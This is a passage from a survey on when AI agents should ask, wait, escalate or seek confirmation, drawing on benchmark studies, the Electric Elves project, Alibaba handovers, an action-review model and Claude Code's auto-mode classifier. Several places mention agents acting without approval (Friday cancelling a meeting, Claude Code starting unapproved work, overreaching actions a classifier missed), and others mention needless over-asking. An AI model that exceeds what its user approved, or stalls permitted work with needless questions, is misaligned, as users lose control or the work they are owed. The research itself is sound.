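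They expected commitment to grow at different rates for different facts. Answers about the goal should lose their value quickly, because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal. Answers about inputs should lose value more slowly, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by exploring. A constraint can go unnoticed until the agent has broken it, and applying it late may mean reworking finished material.

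The bound assumes that an agent can't undo work that depends on the missing fact. This is reasonable for an email to the board but too strict for a table in a draft. If the agent has time to rebuild the table, the late answer may still raise its chance of success by almost the full 40 points. Having to do the work twice is a separate loss. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure commitment directly, so their experiment tests how quickly answers lose value rather than the bound itself.

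### What the tables support

The table gives pass@3 for goal and input facts on all three benchmarks and for constraints on SWE-Bench Pro. The number in brackets is how many task-model pairs each row covers when an answer arrives.

| Missing fact | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
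| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

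Telling an agent the goal after 10 percent of the trajectory still helps, although the first headline claim is that the answer loses nearly all its value by then. On MCP-Atlas, success fell steeply, from 0.78 when the answer came at 10 percent to 0.50 when it came at 30 percent, but this was still above the 0.40 for agents that got no answer. The claim is wrong for SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that got the answer at 90 percent scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for no answer, and so kept about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing the goal from the start.

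If the bound were correct, that result would mean that fewer than a third of the agents' actions depended on the goal, even near the end, which contradicts the prediction that almost all of them do. More likely, the agents rewrote code they had already written. Part of the effect may also come from how the researchers set the injection points. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action, and in those all five answers came after that action, including the one at "90 percent".

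The MCP-Atlas figures offer little support for the second claim, that an answer about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task, much longer than an answer about the goal does. At 30 percent of the way through, the goal answer gave a gain of 0.10 over no answer and the input answer gave 0.03, each about a quarter of its gain at 10 percent. At 50 percent, the input answer's gain was still 0.03, but this is less than one additional success among the 28 combinations would add.

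The third and most surprising claim, that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, rests mainly on answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas. The success rate there fell to 0.25 when the answer came 90 percent of the way through the task, compared with 0.33 for no answer, a difference of about two successes in 28. For goals the difference was 0.01. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all did better than no answer. The study tested only for significant improvement over no answer, so it couldn't establish that late answers do harm.

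Late answers can do harm in some runs. In one budget report, the agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands. Some introduced rounding errors when they converted the tables they had already finished, and got lower scores for partial progress than if they had never known. The averages don't show that this is typical.

TheAgentCompany can't settle any of these questions because its tasks were too hard for the agents. Even with complete instructions, they had a pass@3 of only 0.20 on the goal tasks, and they scored zero on the constraint tasks in every condition. An answer could therefore do little to raise their scores. The constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas have the same problem, since agents scored 0.12 both with complete instructions and with no answer.

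The rows are also less informative than their sizes suggest. Several of the 18 goal combinations on MCP-Atlas involve the same task with different models, so they aren't independent. On SWE-Bench Pro, some answers at 10 percent produced better results than complete instructions did. This is probably chance, although a separate message may also be easier to notice than a detail in a long prompt. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for outcome-critical goals and constraints, and no later than 30 percent, with none for inputs at any point.

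They also argue that the timing effects depend on the task rather than the model. Their evidence is Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings that equals 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Between pairs of models, it was 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 over all benchmarks. However, these correlations compare success rates, so two models that fail the same impossible tasks will agree closely even if timing affects them differently. Agreement was highest on the benchmark with the most failures.

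The evidence on wasted work is more consistent. The researchers counted the actions an agent took before receiving each answer but didn't take when it had complete instructions. Between the earliest and latest answers, the share of these actions rose from 38 to 53 percent on MCP-Atlas and from 0 to 22 percent on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro, their number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on waste.

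For most purposes, then, the results support asking early but not a cutoff. On MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, an answer given at the 10 percent mark did at least as well as any later one for every type of fact. However, the experiment gave agents the right fact without their having to ask for it, whereas an agent that has to ask must first discover what is missing. Opus 4.6 could identify only 11 percent of blockers without exploring.

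### When models chose their own moment

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50 percent of the way through. If the MCP-Atlas results hold for these tasks, a question about the goal would have been late by then.

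The researchers describe the sessions as unscripted, but the prompt told the models that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it. This makes it more striking that Gemini 3 Flash did not ask. The low rates of asking may not carry over to other settings. Pu and colleagues used the same wording with the same models on a larger selection of tasks from TheAgentCompany, and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 32 percent.

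Gulati and colleagues also call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked questions in 52 percent of sessions. That rate alone doesn't show that it asked too much when the tasks have facts missing. Needless or repeated questions would be better evidence, and Pu and colleagues found them in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 11 percent of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 only 3 percent, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that asking fewer questions works better.

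Newer models have since replaced all of these. In October 2026, the top scores on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* were 88 percent on MCP-Atlas and 99 percent on a second version of SWE-Bench Pro. A more capable agent might make good use of an answer that came too late for Sonnet 4.5, or it might work so quickly that it finishes the wrong report before the user sees the question.

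## Waiting for an answer

In the experiment on late clarifications, every answer arrived on schedule. Real users go to lunch, miss the notification, or read it and forget to reply. An agent that asks a question therefore has to decide how long to wait, what to do in the meantime, and what to do if nobody answers.

### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they gave members of their own group software assistants called Electric Elves. Each person had an agent named Friday that rescheduled meetings, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the hardest thing for Friday to judge was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday did, but if Friday asked and got no reply, everyone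 else was left waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to decide for itself and when to hand the decision over. Once it had handed a decision over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which kept the colleagues in the room waiting too. The researchers then had Friday decide on its own if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This led one Friday agent to cancel the group's weekly research meeting by mistake, and another to volunteer Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other people attending.

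The time limit ended the wait, but the agent then had to make a decision it was often not good enough to make. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with a planned sequence of steps, called a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent can give the decision to a human (H), take it back (A), or buy time by changing the deadline (D), for instance by postponing the meeting. The five-minute rule is written H(5)A. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, gives the user more time, and only then decides for itself.

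The best time to take a decision back depends on the situation. Let *Q*_H and *Q*_A be the expected quality of the user's decision and the agent's, *W*(*t*) the loss from leaving the matter undecided until time *t*, and *ρ* the constant rate at which the user replies. If the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

*U*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *ρ*e^(−*ρt*) [*Q*_H − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + e^(−*ρT*) [*Q*_A − *W*(*T*)].

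The agent should keep waiting while the loss per minute, *W*′(*T*), is smaller than *ρ*(*Q*_H − *Q*_A), the reply rate multiplied by the advantage of having the user decide. The best time in bounded deferral also comes from comparing two rates.

The Electric Elves' users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computers and about an hour to answer one on a handheld device. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 units more than one made by Friday, the user's agent. Each minute of waiting then gains 2 units on average if the user is in the office, and 0.17 if the user is out with a handheld. If Friday asks ten minutes before a meeting, waiting loses almost nothing until the meeting starts, and perhaps 1 unit per minute once people are sitting in the room. Friday should therefore keep waiting for a user in the office even after the start, but take the decision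 back from a user who is out as soon as the meeting begins. A fixed five-minute limit would make Friday decide five minutes before the meeting, which is too early in both cases.

An agent can still be right to wait indefinitely for an answer if the loss per minute stays low enough, as with bounded deferral. Waiting indefinitely failed for the Electric Elves because the loss rose quickly once people had gathered for a meeting.

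Delaying an action to wait for a reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who hardly ever replies won't use the extra time and one who replies quickly doesn't need it. Each postponement of a meeting is also more annoying than the last, so one long delay is usually better than several short ones. The final version of Friday, which used a Markov decision process (a method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain), in effect ruled out a fourth postponement.

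For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated an expected utility of 14.8 if Friday decided at once, −277 if it waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it waited and then took the decision back. Adding a postponement raised the last figure only to 42.05, and when the user was away from the department, it lowered the expected utility from 31.4 to 28.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking the decision back at the right time. The value for waiting indefinitely is so low because Scerri and colleagues assumed that losses grow exponentially.

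About ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Friday never repeated its earlier disasters, and most of its remaining mistakes were asking a few minutes sooner than necessary. These results are encouraging, but they come from a before-and-after comparison within the developers' own research group. The users also adapted to the agents, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

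### Searching, working or asking

Friday had little to do while it waited, but a current agent can often look for the missing fact itself or carry on with parts of the task that don't need it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an October 2026 analysis by Hanzhao Wang, Shengjie Liu and Zhengchao Wang, shows how to combine these options. Its running example is an agent choosing a supplier without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the purchasing manager may know it.

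Time passes in periods. In each one, the agent can search once or complete one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. The manager is available with probability *a* and can answer one question per period. A question stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the fact and withdraws the question. There are four costs:

- *w* for each period in which the task is unfinished
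- *c* for each search
- *κ* for notifying the person of a question
- *η* for the person's time in answering it

Pu and colleagues likewise count delay as a cost of asking separate from the interruption itself.

The fact is in the records with probability *p*, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability *α*. Every failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there at all. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

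*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ].

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, this probability starts at 30 percent and falls with each failure, to 21, 14, 8, 4 and then 2 percent after the fifth.

If the agent has no other work left, its best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when to ask, and the other determines when to stop searching after asking. In the paper's example, *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. Once the question is open, another search is worthwhile while the person is away if

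*q*(*k*)(*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

A successful search saves the time the person would spend answering and an average wait of 1/*a* periods, which together come to 3 units. The agent should therefore keep searching until it has failed five times, since 3 × 0.043 is more than 0.1 and 3 × 0.022 is less.

When an agent should ask depends on *κ*, the penalty for notifying the person. If the agent asks at once, its expected total penalty is *κ* + 2.48. If it searches first and asks only after a failure, the total is 0.7*κ* + 2.96, with *κ* multiplied by 0.7 because the agent avoids the notification 30 percent of the time. The two totals are equal when *κ* is about 1.6, so the agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5. It should ask after one failed search if *κ* is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

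Either threshold can be higher. When the penalty for notification is small, the agent asks immediately and then makes up to five searches while it waits. When the penalty is 60 units, it makes a sixth search before asking, although it would have stopped at five with a question already open. The extra search is worthwhile because finding the answer would avoid the penalty, which is no longer possible once the agent has asked.

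### Why other work can favor asking sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, since it can keep busy. But the work can also make asking earlier the better choice. Suppose that one search is enough to show whether the records contain the fact, which they do half the time. Let *w*, *κ* and *η* all be 1, with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1 as before. The expected total costs are as follows:

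| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent searches first and finds the fact, it still needs another period to do the work. This happens half the time, so the work adds an average of 0.50 periods. If the agent asks first and the person is available, it can do the work while the person answers. It needs an extra period for the work only if the person is away and the search succeeds. This happens a quarter of the time, so the work adds an average of only 0.25 periods. The difference is enough to make asking first slightly better overall.

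An agent that can withdraw a question also has more reason to ask it. If the agent in the second row had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4 and searching first would cost 3.60, so it would search first. When it can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking first costs 3.55 and becomes the better choice. The person then gets a question every time instead of half the time, and answers 75 percent of the time instead of 50. The extra notifications and answers add 0.75 to the cost, but finishing sooner and searching less reduce it by 0.80.

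These differences are small, but the pattern is common. When agents could search repeatedly, Wang, Liu and Wang found that one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the single-task settings they tried. Withdrawing questions lowered the total cost in all of those settings and raised the number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of them. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge its timing. However, the model assigns no cost to withdrawing a question, although a manager who has spent five minutes looking for a delivery limit will be annoyed if the agent withdraws its question.

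### Several agents, one person

When several agents need the same person, an obvious solution is to give each question a priority score and have the person answer the highest one first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no score based only on a question's own task is always optimal. The proof uses three tasks:

| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
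| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and no task has other work left. Each search costs 0.01, and notifying and answering cost 0.05 each. One search is enough to show whether the fact is in the records.

With only A and B, the person should answer A while B's agent searches. In the first period, the two delays add 5 to the total, and the question, answer and search add 0.11. B's search fails 90 percent of the time, and a failure adds another 1.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the search fails 25 percent of the time, and a failure adds another 4.1. The expected total is then 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135, slightly more.

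With C added, the first period costs 5.61. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail and leave both B and C in the queue:

5.61 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 7.65.

If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed and leave only C:

5.61 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36.

So A should come before B when they are the only tasks, but after B when there is a third, even though A and B haven't changed. A score calculated from each task alone can't produce both orders. Such reversals are rare, though. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2 percent and changed the best decision in only 0.8 percent.

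Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so the paper proposes an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates each task's cost if it had a person to itself. It then adds a "price of shared attention" for every pair of tasks, the extra cost of having the two share one person. If two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 are both waiting for someone who is available half the time, the task with a delay cost of 1 waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. In each period, the policy picks the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

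Wang, Liu and Wang compared this policy with others on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. All figures are in percent:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07 | 1.87 | – |
| Each task planned separately | 1.24 | 21.0 | 1.1 |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9 | 236.2 | 18.2 |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1 | 138.3 | 28.7 |
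| Always ask, in random order | 58.8 | 330.9 | 30.6 |

The savings of 18 to 31 percent over simple rules come mostly from planning each task well. Coordinating the tasks saved only another 1.1 percent on average in these small sets of tasks. In a separate simulation, coordination saved more as the queue grew, from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48.

The researchers also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out purchasing tasks while the policies determined when to search, work or ask. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, coordination saved 11.2 percent. The standard deviation was 27.2 percent over only ten sets of tasks, so this figure alone would be weak evidence, but it is close to the 9.4 percent the mathematical model predicts. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, coordination saved nothing.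 The language model made no mistakes in reading the documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that wrongly think they have found the answer.

### Testing the assumptions

The pairwise policy requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When the researchers gave it wrong estimates, its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent, with a worst case of 10.26 percent. Both maximums came from underestimating the person's availability by 20 percentage points. Planning each task separately did better in that case, with an average gap of 0.53 percent, probably because the pairwise policy was saving the person's attention when it wasn't scarce.

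In the model, a person's availability in one period is also independent of their availability in the next. In practice, someone who has just answered a question is probably still available, and someone who has been silent for an hour may have gone home. An agent should therefore have its questions ready when the person returns, and lower its estimate of the reply rate as the silence continues.

In the model, every answer is correct and the agent never acts on a guess. But a hurried manager may give last year's delivery limit, and an old order may contain one that no longer applies. If a search can return a wrong fact, withdrawing the question also removes a chance to catch the mistake.

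A central controller makes all the decisions, with full knowledge of every task. A company that runs all of a user's agents could build one, but a user with agents from three companies has no such controller. A program on the user's computer could still queue the agents' questions, although it wouldn't know which agents were likely to find their own answers.

Working while waiting also requires the agent to know which steps don't depend on the answer. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents can tell. It had two models build software from a client's incomplete requirements, with 100 tasks per model. In one version, the agent had to finish asking questions before it wrote any code, and in the other it could alternate between asking and coding. For one model, 30 tasks passed only when all the questions came first, and 7 passed only when the agent could alternate. For the other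 model, the numbers were 29 and 3. Agents that learned something new after they started coding may have failed to revise code based on their old assumptions. The study didn't make agents wait for replies, so it is only indirect evidence about work done during a wait.

Some agents can't do any other work while they wait. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes this problem for slow tool calls. If the software that runs the agent handles one call at a time, a long call blocks everything else. The solution is to give the model an interim result that marks the call as still running, then deliver the real result later. The same approach should work when an agent asks a person a question.

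### When no answer comes

Eventually the agent may have nothing left to search and no work left that it can do without the answer. *AgentHabit* distinguishes several ways an agent can then handle the missing information: wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead and flag its assumption, go ahead without flagging it, or leave out the part that depends on the answer.

The formula for taking back a decision helps an agent choose between waiting and going ahead. Suppose the user takes an hour to reply on average and each minute of delay loses 0.1 units. If the user's answer about a chart's color is worth only 1 unit more than the agent's guess, waiting gains about 0.02 units per minute (1/60). That is less than the delay loses, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong guess could send bad figures to the board, and the user's answer is worth 300 units more, waiting gains 5 units per minute, so the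 agent should wait. A default that the user can easily reverse is useful because it makes the user's answer worth only slightly more than the agent's guess.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), made a similar distinction. It suggested stating an assumption that the user could correct instead of asking a trivial question, but warned about mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. The user can correct an assumption only if the agent mentions it, so Liu and colleagues' tests count silently picking a default when essential information is missing as a failure.

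Even reversible defaults can be unwelcome when the user is there to answer. In the blog post *Proceed Without Asking*, elliotmilco complains that Claude Code kept starting work he hadn't approved. When he asked why, the agent reported an instruction stating that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task", though its report may not give the exact wording. An instruction like this tells the agent to assume the user is unavailable. That suits someone who has left for the afternoon, but someone watching the screen has to notice and undo each wrong guess.

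An agent shouldn't treat silence as permission. If it needs approval for an action, it can save its progress and stop until someone replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for long tasks, with a notification by email or Slack. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that never approves high-risk actions or permission requests automatically, even at its most autonomous setting. The system also checks whether anyone is attached to a paused task, so that an agent with nobody to answer it can stop spending money.

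Parking a task protects against an unauthorized action, but the deadline still passes. An agent could use the Electric Elves' third option and try to postpone the deadline. If the board's report is due at noon and the user hasn't approved it, the agent might ask the board's secretary whether one o'clock would do, provided it has permission to contact them.

An agent that can ask for help may give up too easily. *Drift-Bench* (2026) describes a task in which a search returned no results. The agent moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded when it had no option to ask, but when it had the option, it gave up immediately without asking anything. This is a single case, but it suggests that developers should check what else changes when they give an agent a way to ask.

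A reply can also arrive after the agent has changed the question. Suppose the agent offers to delete folder A or folder B, gets no answer, and later offers a choice between B and C instead. If the user then replies "the first one", meaning A, the agent could delete B. *Research-Native by Construction* prevents this by giving each set of choices its own identifier, so that a changed set counts as a new offer. If a reply is ambiguous, the task stays paused, because asking again does less harm than misreading an answer about an irreversible step.

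Timeouts create a similar risk when the agent is waiting for another system to act. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several devices, warns that cancelling a wait doesn't prove that the remote action has stopped. If an agent stops waiting for a payment to go through and sends it again, it may pay the supplier twice, so it should check the status of the first payment before trying again.

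## When to escalate or ask for confirmation

An agent may stop to ask a person for a fact (clarification), for permission (confirmation), or to take over (escalation). These requests take different amounts of effort to answer. The user can approve an email to the board in a few seconds, but a financial controller who must choose between two revenue figures first has to learn what the agent found and tried.

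An agent that combines a request for permission with another question may get an answer it can't use. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave models simulated tasks and replied to any question they ended with by telling them to go ahead. The models then acted after 117 of the 120 questions that asked only for permission, but after only 75 percent of questions that also asked for information, 65 percent of questions that offered an alternative, and 33 percent of questions about timing. If an agent asks whether to send a report now or after a meeting, "yes" doesn't tell it which to do. The agent should therefore settle the facts before it asks for permission.

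### A rule for single cases

Early work on when a machine should hand a case to a person dealt with tasks such as reading printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analyzed programs with a reject option, which lets them decline to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs *d*. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer for case *x*, the program should decline when

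max *P*(*y* | *x*) < 1 − *d*,

where the maximum is over all possible answers. If *d* is 0.1, the program hands over every case in which it is less than 90 percent sure of its best answer.

Chow's rule takes no account of how good the person is. Research on learning to defer, such as *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018), adds this. If all errors are equally bad and *c* is the cost of the person's time, the model should defer when

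*P*(model wrong | *x*) > *P*(person wrong | *x*) + *c*.

Suppose the model is 85 percent sure and *c* is 0.05. It should defer to a person who is right 98 percent of the time, because its 0.15 chance of error is more than the person's 0.02 plus *c*. It should keep the case if the person is right only 80 percent of the time, although it would defer under Chow's rule with a *d* of 0.1.

Neither rule is enough to decide when an agent should hand over a long task. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure of each of ten steps. With a threshold of 90 percent, it would never hand over a step, yet its chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If it applied the same threshold to the whole task, it would hand everything over before starting. The timing also affects the person's chance of success, because a mistake at step two can spoil later steps, and a person who takes over at step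 nine has to deal with any errors made so far.

### Handing over customers at Alibaba

A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gives some evidence about late handovers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For 17 days in August 2024, about half the workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, which made up about 6 percent of all chats. These workers could take over from the agent at any time, and they answered the remaining chats themselves. The other workers answered all their chats without the agent.

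The agent made standard chats about 15 percent shorter but lowered their average rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week didn't change significantly. Chats that the agent couldn't handle became about 2 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, probably because the workers switched away from them less often. Alibaba had assigned the workers at random, so these differences are good evidence of the supervised agent's effects.

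The evidence about escalation is weaker. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how a person became involved, and matched each to a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled alone. The table shows how the two differed. Wang and colleagues read their coefficients for the logarithm of chat length as percentages, which overstates some effects and understates others, so the table gives those coefficients converted to percentage changes.

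| How a person took over | Chats | Length | Customers returning | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| An algorithm flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| An algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

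The algorithm tended to flag frustration late in a chat, while workers stepped in much earlier. After the late handovers, workers averaged 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and showed less initiative in finding solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers make less effort when a customer already seems lost, and that early intervention prevents this.

That may be right, but nobody randomized when the workers took over. The matching used twelve features of the chat, customer and worker, which couldn't identify control customers who would have become equally angry. A group selected for frustration would probably give low ratings however early a worker took over. The 0.40-point difference in ratings between worker-initiated and frustration-triggered handovers could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.26. The 9-point difference in returning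 customers is much clearer. Alibaba could test the explanation directly by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover.

Customers rated the chats that nobody took over almost as badly as the frustration-triggered ones, but they came back no more often than customers in the matched chats. These customers may have disliked the agent's manner even when it solved their problem, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the agent should have escalated.

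### Checking a long task partway through

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats confirmation as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. In 33 of the 40 trials, the person checked the result, searched the record for the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps.

The schedule balances the time spent on checks against the time spent on searching and redoing. Let *i* be the last step the user has verified and *j* the next one the user will check. The expected time to finish is

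*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*_confirm + *P*(no error) *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) [*t*_diagnose + *t*_correct + *t*_redo + *V*(*m* − 1)].

Here *V*(*k*) is the expected time from step *k* onward with the best schedule, and the sum runs over every step between *i* and *j*. The times to diagnose and redo grow with the number of steps since the last check. The method starts from the final step, which the user always checks, and works backward to find the best place for each earlier check.

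The researchers then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent got each step right 87.5 to 93 percent of the time, so it had about a one-third chance of completing each task without an error. Participants did each task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them.

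Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors. The checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. The main comparison seems to include only trials with an error. Extra checks can only add time to an error-free run, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, especially with a more reliable agent. For example, an agent that is 99 percent reliable per step has an 89 percent chance of finishing a 12-step task without an error.

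Participants also had nothing else to do, so a check didn't interrupt other work. For a user who has left the screen, *t*_confirm should include the harm of the interruption and the wait for a reply. The model includes only time, so it is a poor guide to steps the agent can't redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Executing, asking or refusing

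A separate model can also review each action before it runs. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. The model asks when the action is acceptable in principle but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and refuses when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted.

The training data came from agents working in real business software, such as ticketing and health record systems, filled with invented content. Two language models labeled each step, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set. They used 7,767 labeled steps for training and 1,436 for testing, and kept an email service out of the training data as a separate test.

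If *p*_E and *p*_A are the model's probabilities for executing and asking, and it has not already refused, it executes the action when

*p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A) ≥ *τ*.

The threshold *τ* plays the same role as 1 − *d* in Chow's rule. A company can raise *τ* to get more questions without retraining the model. A threshold of 0.78 gave the best balance for a password manager, and 0.38 did for a ticketing system.

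The table gives the results in percent. Over-asking is the share of actions the model should have executed but asked about, and under-asking is the share it should have asked about but executed.

| Model | Accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar services: Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Familiar services: Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Familiar services: GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
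| New email service: Safety Sentry | 85.4 | 16.5 | 7.7 |
| New email service: Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8 | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| New email service: GPT-5.5 | 76.3 | 30.9 | 7.7 |

The other models had no training on these labels, so the 18-point lead on familiar services partly reflects practice with the researchers' own standards. The lead of less than 5 points on the email service is a fairer estimate. But Safety Sentry was better at adapting to individual users. When a note about the user's preferences changed the right decision, it was correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.7.

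Even a low rate of over-asking can make most questions needless. About a third of the steps in the test set called for a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. Suppose only 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions need a question. At its error rates for familiar services, Safety Sentry would ask 19 useful questions and 49 needless ones. At its rates for the email service, it would ask about 18 useful questions and 162 needless ones.

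### Approval fatigue

People who get many such requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove users are inattentive, because most of the commands are probably safe.

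Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Still, the drop is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

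Anthropic made this automatic check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, often because it treated a vague instruction as consent. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

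Users approve plans less readily than single commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans involve more matters of taste, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure attention. But the difference suggests that people will engage with a request that covers a meaningful decision.

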